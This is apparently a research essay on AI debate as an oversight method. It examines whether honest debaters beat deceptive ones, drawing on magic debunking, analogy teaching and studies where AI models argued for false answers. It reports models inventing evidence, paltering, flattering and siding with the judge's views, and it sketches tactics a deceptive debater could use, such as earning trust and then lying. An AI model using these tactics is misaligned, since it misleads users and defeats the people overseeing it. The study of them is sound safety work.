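Uri Geller, an Israeli performer, became famous in the 1970s for appearing to bend spoons with his mind. The producers of *The Tonight Show* invited him to appear in August 1973 and asked the magician James Randi how to prevent trickery. Randi advised the prop staff, who kept the spoons and other objects away from Geller until the show began. According to Time's *James Randi*, Geller did not perform a single feat in 22 minutes.

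The new arrangement denied him any chance to prepare the objects. SMU's *Psychics*, a page of course notes, describes a trick that depends on such preparation, in which a performer finds the one metal film can that contains water. Before the show, he presses the bottoms of the soft aluminium cans outward so that they wobble. During the show, he kicks the table, and the heavy can rocks at a different rate from the empty ones.

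One failed performance does not prove that a person has no powers, because nerves or bad luck could also explain it. Uri Geller said on the show that he did not feel strong. But if genuine powers come and go, there is no obvious reason for them to fail just when someone else looks after the props. A pattern of such failures would be strong evidence of trickery, and another of Randi's projects produced such a pattern. He sent two young magicians to a parapsychology laboratory in St. Louis, where researchers took them for psychics. When the researchers tightened their procedures, the magicians' results declined sharply.

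Randi's knowledge of how such tricks work also mattered. On another television show, a psychic seemed to turn the pages of a book with his mind. Time reports that Randi scattered bits of Styrofoam around the book and asked him to repeat the feat. The man refused, because he had been blowing on the pages and his breath would have moved the Styrofoam too. A judge with no knowledge of conjuring might not have thought of this test, but anyone could understand the result. An honest debater could likewise help a judge by proposing a change that would expose a deceiver's method.

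Removing the rigged props still left room for a false explanation. According to a *New York Times Magazine* profile quoted in *Set the TiVo!*, the failure made Uri Geller's gifts seem more real to the public, who reasoned that a magician's tricks would work every time. Geller said the show had made his career.

If this were true, even a well-controlled test could backfire, but the evidence for it is poor. Palko (2020), in *The standard narrative on the Uri Geller/Amazing Randi conflict*, notes that Uri Geller seems to be the main source of the story. Geller said the failure got him booked on *The Merv Griffin Show*, but he had already appeared there on 19 July, 13 days before *The Tonight Show*. Palko also finds no evidence that Geller's career took off in late 1973. The biologist Greg Mayer (2023) has shown the recording to students for nearly two decades and doesn't think any of them were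 impressed by Geller's psychic abilities. They were taking a course on pseudoscience, so they may have been more sceptical than the television audience.

### Does surprise favour the truth?

The best argument for demonstrations is that their outcomes depend on the facts. If a belief is true, every prediction that really follows from it will come true, so an honest demonstration can surprise only someone who is wrong about something. A deceiver who calls a true belief a myth therefore can't produce a real result that contradicts it.

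The argument is sound, but only if the judge sees the outcome and the deceiver did not arrange it. The presenter at the equator arranged the outcome by pouring the water. *The Tonight Show* kept Uri Geller from arranging outcomes, and he produced no surprises there.

A deceiver can also stage a result by choosing which attempts to show. Suppose a presenter pours the water fairly, and small leftover currents make each basin equally likely to turn either way. The northern basin will turn counterclockwise and the southern one clockwise in a quarter of the attempts. A deceiver who films every attempt will therefore need four on average to get a convincing video, without manipulating the water or editing the film. The judge would have to know about the discarded attempts to see that the video proves nothing.

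The outcome must also test the belief in dispute. The balloon video surprises the judge because the judge is wrong about balloons, which fits the argument. But the deceiver then uses that surprise as evidence against a different belief that is true.

The feeling of surprise also doesn't reliably separate true corrections from false ones. People tend to remember a correction better when they were confident in their mistake, an effect psychologists call hypercorrection. Most experiments on it used only true corrections, but *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) also tested false ones. Students answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then saw a word to learn, either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. When their original answer was wrong, students remembered the new word better the more confident they had been, and this effect was equally strong for true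 and false corrections.

Confidence did not have this effect when the original answer was right and the new word was false. In the first experiment, 29 students later had to give the true answers. They were correct on 60% of the questions they had got right before seeing a false word, and did better where they had been more confident at the start. The students knew they had to learn the new word even if they disagreed with it, so the experiments measure memory more directly than persuasion. The results suggest that a deceiver would find it easier to replace one error with another than to overturn a confident true belief. A judge who was sure that the balloon would move backward may readily learn a false reason why it moves forward.

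In a text-only debate, the judge doesn't see the outcome. An honest debater writes that the balloon moved forward, and a deceptive one writes that the ball did. Either report may surprise the judge, who still has to decide whether to believe it, as with any other refutation. The honest debater regains an advantage only if the judge can check the outcome, for example by driving with a helium balloon and a ball on a string in the car.

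## Can a bridging analogy lead a judge to a false conclusion?

A judge in a text-only debate cannot watch the balloon, but may remember how a bubble moves in a bottle of water. An analogy can use that memory as evidence, so the judge doesn't have to trust a debater's report of an experiment. Analogies can also work where a demonstration fails. *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change* (Clement, 2013) describes an experiment by Johsua and Dupin with students who thought that a light bulb uses up electric current. Few changed their minds when they saw data showing the same current on both sides of the bulb, but a significant number did after a discussion that compared the current to a train on a circular track.

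### From a spring to a table

When Brown and Clement interviewed 21 high-school students who had never studied physics, 14 maintained that a table does not push up on a book lying on it. Physicists say that the table bends very slightly under the book and pushes back, as a spring would. The lesson that Clement describes leads students to this view through four cases:

1. A hand pushes down on a spring.
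2. A book lies on a foam pad.
3. A book lies on a thin, flexible board.
4. A book lies on a table.

The teacher asks about each case in turn, and the students extend the idea of springiness a little each time, until they apply it to a table whose bending they cannot see.

The first case, or anchor, has to be chosen carefully. Stephens and Clement (2008), in *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge*, look for anchors that about 70% of students answer correctly and confidently. The hand on the spring passed easily, since 93% of students answered correctly and 80% were confident. A fist hitting a brick wall illustrates the same physics, but only 40% of students thought the wall exerts a force on the fist, and only 22% were confident of it.

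In the classroom comparison, students who took the bridging lessons raised their average test score from 24.7% to 79.2%. Students in traditional classes gained 28.2 percentage points, about half as much. The analogies may not account for the whole gain, because the lessons also included a demonstration. To show that a desk bends, the teacher bounced a beam of light off a mirror lying on it, and the spot on the wall dropped when someone stood on the desk. Some students changed their minds after the spring, some after a bridge and others after the demonstration.

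David Brown ran a narrower test, which Clement also describes. Students read either the chain of analogies or a textbook passage of the same length that gave many examples of the same law. Those who read the analogies improved significantly more, so the step-by-step order seems to help. But both comparisons taught a true idea, that the table pushes up, so neither shows how far a similar chain could move students toward a false belief.

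### What makes a link valid

Experts also use bridges to test their own analogies. In *Methods for Evaluating the Validity of Hypothesized Analogies*, Clement recorded professionals in technical fields thinking aloud about unfamiliar problems. When they doubted that two cases were alike, some invented an intermediate case and compared it with each of the two. Both comparisons have to hold for the same relationship, and even then the conclusion is only plausible, because an analogy isn't a logical proof.

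A debater who uses an analogy to predict an outcome needs the relationship that causes the outcome in one case to hold in the next. The spring pushes up because the hand has compressed it, and the foam, the board and the table all push up because the book has deformed them.

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguishes the attributes of objects, such as being round or red, from the relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. A good analogy preserves relations and can ignore attributes. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but people compare the two because electrons were thought to circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun.

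A judge who ignores attributes can still be misled. "Tied to the car by a string" is a relation that holds for both the balloon and the ball. A deceptive debater can add the false causal claim that the string carries the object along with the car, and the result has the structure of a good analogy. To reject it, the judge has to know that the string isn't what moves the balloon forward.

Small steps don't guarantee a sound chain either. A row of balloons could run from helium-filled to air-filled, with each balloon almost identical to its neighbour. At some point in the row, the balloons become heavier than the air they displace, and from there on they move backward when the car speeds up. The book's chain has no such turning point, because every surface bends at least slightly under a weight.

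### Two chains in the same car

The honest debater can start with a bubble in a bottle of water. *Physics Question #161* (science.ca, 2004) includes a similar example, a bubble in a tanker truck full of water. When the truck accelerates, people expect the heavy water to surge toward the back, leaving the bubble at the front.

A small float tied to the bottom of the bottle makes a good bridge. It sits in water, as the bubble does, and is held from below by a string, as the balloon is. The last step replaces the water with air and the float with a helium balloon. In all three cases, the surrounding fluid presses harder from the rear and pushes the lighter object forward.

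Once a judge accepts the honest debater's conclusion that the helium balloon moves forward, the deceptive debater can use it as the anchor for a false claim that the ball does too. The bridge could be a party balloon filled with air and hanging from the roof on a string, which looks like the helium balloon and hangs like the ball. The deceptive debater says that the car pulls along whatever is tied to it, so the party balloon moves forward, and so does the ball.

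The first step in this chain is wrong. The rubber skin makes the party balloon slightly heavier than the air it displaces, so the balloon swings backward.

| Object | Compared with the fluid it displaces | Movement when the vehicle speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble in water | Lighter | Forward |
| Tethered float in water | Lighter | Forward |
| Helium balloon in air | Lighter | Forward |
| Hanging party balloon in air | Slightly heavier | Backward |
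| Hanging ball in air | Much heavier | Backward |

Alaska's Geophysical Institute explains the difference with one rule, that "down" inside the car tilts toward the rear while the car accelerates. A weight on a string hangs along this new "down", and a helium balloon rises against it, which moves the balloon forward. The balloon and the ball are therefore analogous, but the valid analogy predicts that they will move in opposite directions.

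### Analogies that misled people

Bad analogies often mislead well-educated people even when no one is trying to deceive them. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) identify eight ways in which analogies gave medical students false beliefs. In one of their main examples, many students assumed that the whole heart behaves like a single fibre of skeletal muscle, which produces less force if it is stretched too far. They concluded that hearts fail because they have stretched too much. The heart actually weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges in response.

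The comparison is tempting because both cases involve muscle and their graphs look similar. A fibre's force rises with its length and then levels off, and the heart's output does the same as the volume of blood in it increases. But if the stretching continues, the fibre's force falls, while the output of a heart in a living body does not. Skeletal fibres also work at full activation all the time, while the activation of heart muscle varies, so students who reasoned from skeletal muscle overlooked the actual cause of the failure. Some physicians made the same mistake, and it appeared in some textbooks.

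Warnings did not reliably prevent such errors. Teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes. Students know that blood vessels are flexible, but they still tended to explain everything that opposes blood flow as if the vessels were rigid, although most had learned about the other factors. Spiro and colleagues conclude that telling people where an analogy fails isn't enough. They recommend adding a second analogy that correctly conveys what the first gets wrong.

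Their examples came from open-ended questioning in studies that mostly had other aims. They do not report how many students held each false belief, or compare these students with others who learned the material without analogies. The evidence shows that misleading analogies can persist through years of training, but not how often. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes. In research Clement cites, many thought that atoms are alive and divide like cells, apparently because of analogies used in their lessons.

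Experiments have also tested resemblances that should have made no difference. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when a description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another study, 42 political science students recommended responses to an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past events influenced their advice. The groups were small, but the comparisons influenced the coaches and sportswriters even though they presumably knew a great deal about football.

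An analogy may still be no more dangerous than any other plausible reason. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. People were 7.4 percentage points more likely to think a president had chosen the best strategy when he defended a foreign policy with a historical analogy than when he used no analogy. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut instinct, but no better than other reasoned justifications.

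These experiments used single comparisons, and the foreign policy questions had no answer that the researchers could mark as true. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a chain of bridging cases works better for true conclusions than for false ones. A direct test could give judges chains with equally familiar anchors and equally small steps, half leading to true conclusions and half to false ones.

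### Can an opponent point out the broken link?

An honest opponent can answer a false chain as soon as someone presents it, a chance the medical students' teachers could not count on. If a chain starts from a true anchor and ends in a false conclusion, at least one of its links must be broken, and the honest debater only has to find a broken link. A judge who is 95% sure of one link and 50% sure of another should be at most 50% sure that the whole chain holds. Longer chains give a deceiver more places to hide the break, but the opponent can still direct the judge to a single step.

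In the car, the opponent can say that the helium balloon is lighter than the air it displaces and that the ball is heavier. The judge can easily confirm this, because a released balloon rises and a released ball falls. But the balloon and the ball also differ in other ways, such as the balloon being tied to the floor and the ball to the roof. A judge who doesn't know what pushes the balloon forward can't tell which difference matters.

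A deceptive debater can use the same uncertainty against an honest chain of analogies. In *ball floating in elevator*, an online physics discussion, bc (2009) objected to comparing a ball in water with a helium balloon in a car because air is compressible and water is not. The objection was presumably sincere, and the difference is real. It also sounds relevant, since the usual explanation of the balloon's motion is that air piles up at the rear of the car, and water can hardly do that.

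The analogy holds despite this difference, because accelerating water also presses harder from the rear, even though it barely compresses. A participant in another online discussion, *What does a helium balloon do on the ISS*, tested this with a small float in a large bottle of water, and the float moved forward when the bottle accelerated. If the effect depended on compressing the fluid, the float should have moved forward little or not at all.

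A well-chosen intermediate case can therefore help a judge decide whether a difference matters. In two problems from Clement's study of expert reasoning, such cases led to opposite conclusions. In one, a man compared pushing a heavy wheel uphill to pushing a lever hinged to the ground, but worried that a lever's pivot stays still while the point where a wheel touches the ground keeps moving. He then imagined a wheel with spokes but no rim, which is in effect a set of levers, and became more confident, correctly, that the comparison was sound.

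The same man compared a coiled spring to a straight rod bending under a weight. This time he noticed that a bent rod gets steeper along its length, while a stretched spring has a constant slope. He then imagined a spring with square coils, and this bridge helped him realise that the wire twists as well as bends. The rod analogy had given him the right answer about which spring would stretch further, but it had left out an important part of the cause.

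An honest debater could do something similar by suggesting two identical balloons on identical strings, one filled with helium and the other with air. With both tied to the same point in the middle of the car, the helium balloon would float above that point and the air balloon would hang below it. If the string caused the forward movement, both balloons would move forward, but only the helium balloon does. The judge can follow this comparison without equations, but has to try it or already trust the result.

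Honest debaters also have less freedom in choosing an anchor, because it must be familiar and the judge must accept it for a reason that carries over to the disputed case. Stephens and Clement call an anchor "brittle" if a small change to it makes people's intuition fail. Their example comes from a 1989 test by Clement, Brown and Zietsman, in which students were asked about two identical carts with a compressed spring between them; 96% answered correctly and 83% were confident. The case transferred poorly to others, apparently because students had relied on its symmetry instead of thinking about how a spring pushes.

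In a better anchor, two hands pressed on two springs with a board between them, but only one hand moved. The springs compressed equally, which showed that the forces were equal even though the movements were not. Lessons built around this case produced an average gain of 44.2 percentage points, compared with 14.5 in the control group. Finding such an anchor took repeated testing with students. A deceiver's search is easier, because any familiar case with the desired outcome will do, as long as the judge doesn't notice that its cause is different.

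## Do AI persuaders do better when they argue for the truth?

An AI debater can combine classroom techniques in one conversation by refuting a belief, offering an analogy and answering whatever the judge says next. Several research groups have measured how persuasive such conversations are by assigning the same model to argue for true answers in some cases and false ones in others. No opposing debater takes part in these experiments, so the participants are like judges in consultancy.

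### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

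People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. These gaps overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people who worked alone already got 70% of the questions right, so a truthful persuader often had no wrong answer to correct. The table therefore compares accuracy with that of the people who worked alone. It also includes a follow-up study that used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different quiz.

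| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct with a truthful persuader | Correct with a deceptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Measured this way, lies moved people at least as far as the truth did. But Liu and colleagues point out that people who start out mostly right have less room to improve than to get worse. Claude corrected 41% of the errors people would have made alone (12.2 out of 29.8), and led them to get wrong only 22% of the questions they would have answered correctly (15.1 out of 70.2).

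Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If people either know an answer or guess between the two options, 70% accuracy means that they knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%, getting half of those right. Claude's lies could then have turned about half of the lucky guesses into wrong answers without changing any answers that people knew. The quiz results therefore fit an account in which arguing for the truth gives a persuader no advantage with people who are guessing, and lies fail only with people who know the answer. This account is too simple if some people held firm misconceptions, and testing it requires measuring how sure each person was.

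Claude's advantage over human persuaders seems to have come partly from its style. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. The frequency of these words statistically accounted for part of its extra success, and a deceptive debater can sound certain as easily as an honest one.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure, so that their belief had similar room to rise or fall. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. Each then had a short text conversation with an AI that argued either for or against the theory. An automated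 fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the AI that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The second study used the standard GPT-4o, with permission to invent evidence, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. One participant in that study went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after the AI supplied fabricated evidence.

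Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But part of the difference may come from the limits of the scale. Belief started at 55 on average, and someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, while anyone who starts at 40 or above can fall that far.

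The design also doesn't show whether the large changes happened because the AI was arguing for the truth. Arguing against a theory may be easier than arguing for one, whichever side is right. Testing this would require an AI to argue, falsely, that real conspiracies never happened.

People did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first study, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. They also found it more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a theory. The second study had similar results. One sentence in the paper, about all four studies together, says that people rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theory. This contradicts the results of these two studies and the paper's abstract and discussion, so the sentence probably names the wrong group.

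### Misleading people with true statements

The third study added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The standard GPT-4o then lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, almost as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. A fact-checking model rated 5.9% of GPT-4o's claims in favor of the theories as false, down from 22.8%.

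The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not try to promote the theory, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did promote the theory, it was about 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. By a rough calculation from these figures, each effect accounts for about half of the overall reduction. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the groups being compared were recruited separately, and the people in the third study were about eleven years younger on average.

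Some persuasion remained even though nearly all the claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A persuader can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, or place two facts side by side to imply something false.

A deceptive debater could palter, or mislead with true statements, about the ball in the accelerating car. It could tell the judge that a string ties the ball to the roof, that the roof is moving forward, and that the ball soon travels as fast as the car. It could add that a helium balloon on a string moves forward in the same car. The judge may then wrongly conclude that the ball swings forward. An opponent who checks each statement will find no lie, and has to supply the missing fact that the ball is much heavier than the air around it.

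The AI also paltered when it was free to lie. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Costello and colleagues' first study and 11.5 points in their second. A debater could therefore deceive while obeying a rule against false statements, although the rule would reduce what a deceiver can do.

### Newer models

The fourth study used four of the most capable models available at the time, left their normal safeguards in place, and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models usually promoted the theory when told to.

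| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when arguing against | Promoting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

Averaged over the three models, the effects of promoting theories and arguing against them were almost equal, at 20.1 and 20.3 points. Claude was more persuasive when it promoted theories, and Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against them. Claude also raised belief the most while making the fewest false claims.

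The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. This is a strong advantage for the truth, but it comes from the model's unwillingness to deceive, so it would not help a judge facing a debater that was willing to.

Costello and colleagues did find one clear difference, in what people said they would post publicly. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public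 than about what they believe. A judge who has to defend a verdict in public might be more careful too, but nobody in this study gave verdicts, and the posts were never published.

### Corrections after a deceptive conversation

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard an AI promote a theory received a correction straight afterwards. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, finishing 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted the theory. In the second, it finished 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

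These people still ended up believing their theory more than those who had heard only the case against it, whose belief fell by 12.1 points in the first study. The misleading conversation may therefore have had some lasting effect, although the two groups' conversations also differed in other ways.

In the fourth study, a corrective conversation undid the deceptive persuasion, but people who had heard truthful arguments against their theory still believed it less afterward. This is encouraging, because warning people about accurate news can make them reject it.

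However, the correcting AI had an unusual advantage because it could read the first AI's instructions and knew which side that AI had been told to argue for. The researchers also told participants that they had probably heard false claims. A debate judge hears each side accuse the other and has no neutral authority like the researchers to rely on. The studies measured belief immediately after the correction, so they don't show how long its effect lasted.

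### How sure people are

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured confidence, which the quiz study left out of its comparison. In four experiments, participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and participants initially got about half right.

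In the first experiment, 123 students finished by discussing a question they were unsure about with GPT-4.5, which always disagreed with them. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage in arguing for the truth with unsure students.

The researchers then combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its previous record could not bias the comparison. Their statistical model gives these estimates:

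| Initial confidence | Persuaded when the AI argued for the truth | Persuaded when the AI argued for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The AI always disagreed with people's initial answers, so those it told the truth had started with a wrong answer, and those it lied to had started with a right one. Confidence made little difference to how easily people with wrong answers were persuaded. It protected people with right answers much more, which accounts for nearly all of the truth advantage. The pattern remained when the researchers left out conversations in which the AI gave up its assigned position.

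People who are confident and correct probably know something that conflicts with the AI's argument. This would also explain the quiz results, where lies may have worked mainly on people who were guessing.

People's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether they have that knowledge. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Explanations and bare hints

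In the third experiment, some of the 420 students had a conversation and others got only a hint, which stated that a particular answer was correct without giving reasons. Only some students found out the right answer after each question.

Among students who received no such feedback, conversations about the first four questions persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with a truthful AI and 48% of those who disagreed with a deceptive one. Hints persuaded 25% when true and 32% when false. The true answers were apparently no more believable on their own, and had an advantage only when the AI argued for them. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes weaknesses in a false position.

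This is some of the best evidence that argument can favour the truth, but trust built up over several conversations might have contributed to the result, because each student's AI was either right about all four questions or wrong about all four. On the first question, before any trust could build up, the AI persuaded 65% of students when it argued for true answers and 59% when it argued for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

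Lies were also more effective overall in conversation than as hints. The last question was one that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI always argued against that answer. It changed the answers of 42% of students who had a conversation and 17% of those who got a hint. The table breaks down these results by what the AI had done on the four earlier questions.

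| Format | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback helped students discount an AI that had misled them. Without feedback, they were about as likely to believe an AI that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. Many had rejected the false claims, but they did not become more suspicious of the AI that made them.

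Feedback can also help a deceiver. The most successful lies in the table came from an AI that students had just seen proved right four times in a row. A deceptive debater could likewise build trust by being truthful, then lie on the question that matters. Judges in a real debate may get no feedback, since debate is meant for questions whose answers they can't check.

Even students who noticed the errors could not tell what caused them. In the first experiment, students whose AI had misled them on all four earlier questions rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely. Someone who thinks an AI is merely careless may keep trusting it on subjects where it seems competent.

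### The methods persuaders used

Jones and colleagues used an AI to label the methods used in 3,563 conversations, after two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. AI persuaders relied more on mathematics and on general principles, such as scientific laws, when they argued for the truth. The odds that they used mathematics were 62% lower when their answer was false.

AI persuaders more often began by acknowledging the other person's view when they argued for falsehoods, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but…". This resembles the opening of a refutation. It was associated with less success overall, but not after the researchers controlled for the other methods used in the same conversation. The result gives no reason to think that a sympathetic opening is a sign of an honest refutation.

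False statements were a much better sign of which side an AI was arguing for. They appeared in 94% of conversations where the AI argued for a falsehood and 7% of those where it argued for the truth. When an AI is free to lie, a judge who recognises a false statement therefore has good reason to doubt the AI's answer.

False statements are a weaker sign of deception in human persuaders, who made them in 88% of their conversations when arguing for falsehoods but also in 35% when arguing for the truth. One person arguing for the truth wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", a mistake that could lead a judge to reject the true answer.

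The sign could also disappear if debaters had to avoid false statements, because a deceiver would then have to mislead people using only true ones. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, persuaders were allowed to lie and hardly ever misled people without also saying something false. But misleading statements were associated with greater success, and they were the hardest method to identify. Even the researchers who labelled the sample often disagreed about them.

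The odds that the AI eventually persuaded someone were also about two and a half times as high if it flattered them in its first message. The AI may have flattered people more when they seemed easier to persuade, so this doesn't prove that flattery works. If it does, both truthful and deceptive debaters can use it.

### Human persuaders and their own beliefs

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. In the final conversation, both argued against the participant's answer, and in about half of the cases they were arguing for the truth.

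| Advisor | Persuaded when arguing for the truth | Persuaded when arguing for a falsehood | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 |

People seemed better at telling true claims from false ones when they talked to another person than when they talked to GPT-5, based on d' values calculated here from the two percentages. GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisors on both sides, but its lead was larger when it argued for falsehoods. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth advantage differs between GPT-5 and human advisors (p = 0.27). If it does, better persuaders may leave judges less able to distinguish honest advice from deception.

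Human persuaders had answered the questions beforehand, so the researchers could tell when a persuader was arguing against their own belief. When arguing for a falsehood, persuaders succeeded 26% of the time if they had recognised it as false and 43% of the time if they had believed it. This fits the idea behind debate that deliberate lying is hard.

But sincere belief did not help people argue for the truth. They succeeded 56% of the time when they had known the right answer and 74% of the time when they had initially got it wrong. In the second group, both people had started with the same wrong answer, so the persuader may have understood why it was tempting. Teachers try to learn the same thing about their students' misconceptions. Each percentage comes from only about 30 conversations, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

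For AI persuaders, truth and belief are harder to separate, because the true answer is usually also the one the model would give if asked directly. Carro and colleagues (2025) isolated belief by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their opinion on each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker AI judge, sometimes defending their own opinion and sometimes the opposite one.

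All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge was also a language model, and it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and however they argued. If similar training had given the judge and the debaters similar opinions, a debater defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's view too. It would then win more often even if it argued just as well against its beliefs. Telling these explanations apart would require questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree.

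Judging by the quality of their arguments, the models did not seem to struggle to argue insincerely. When another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing which were sincere, it tended to find the insincere ones clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also cited more evidence. A judge who rewards polish could therefore favour a debater that doesn't believe what it is arguing.

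### When the judge is confident and wrong

An honest debater arguing for a counterintuitive truth will often face a judge who is sure of the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth changed the minds of about 77% of people who were 90% confident in a wrong answer, only 6 points fewer than among people who were 50% confident. But the questions were mostly factual puzzles with little emotional importance, and no opponent defended the wrong answer, so a real debate could be much harder to win.

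The trouble is that judges who are wrong can't distinguish themselves from judges who are right. Suppose an AI contradicts a group of people who are all 90% confident, and a share r of them are right. About 40% of those who are right will keep their answer, and about 77% of those who are wrong will change theirs, so

accuracy afterwards = 0.40r + 0.77(1 − r)

If 55% of the group are right at the start, as in these experiments, about 57% are right after being contradicted, so a truth advantage of 17 points improves accuracy by only about 2 points. If more than about 56% are right at the start, contradiction makes the group less accurate. For example, a group that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 47%.

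The estimates also suggest that the classroom techniques, which try to make a judge less sure of an existing belief, could help deceptive debaters more than honest ones. Suppose a technique lowered a judge's confidence from 90% to 50%, and the judge then behaved like other people with that level of confidence. The honest debater's success rate would rise from 77% to 83%, while the deceptive debater's would rise from 60% to 82%, because judges who were right would lose the confidence that had helped them resist.

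This may overstate the danger. People who are confident and correct often have knowledge that supports their answer, and they keep that knowledge even if a debater lowers their confidence. Testing this would require an experiment that lowers confidence in true and false beliefs by the same amount and then measures how easily people change their minds.

Debaters who can choose their own side may also leave the judge's mistake unchallenged. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own opinion, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. These questions had no true answers, so the models were not abandoning known facts. If debaters behaved the same way on factual questions, both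 might choose the answer the judge already believed, and a judge who was confidently wrong would not hear the case for the truth.

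## Does an opponent's reply cancel a deceiver's use of the same techniques?

The AI persuaders in those experiments spoke unopposed, so nobody supplied the facts they left out. In a debate, an honest opponent can supply them. But the deceptive side can also answer an honest refutation, so replies favour the truth only if they weaken false arguments more than true ones.

### Three ways to reply

Suppose the deceptive debater has called it a myth that the ball in the accelerating car swings backward, arguing that the string carries the ball along with the roof. If the honest debater only denied that this is a myth, the judge would have one debater's word against the other's and would learn nothing new about the ball.

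A better reply shows which step of the argument is wrong. A string pulls only along its own length, so one that hangs straight down pulls the ball up, not forward. It can pull the ball forward only once the ball is behind the point where the string meets the roof. The judge can check this with a key on a piece of string.

The honest debater could use refutation framing too, saying it is a common misconception that a string carries a hanging object along. The judge then hears each debater call the other's claim a common mistake. The framing doesn't show who is right, so this reply helps the judge only as much as the explanation that comes with it.

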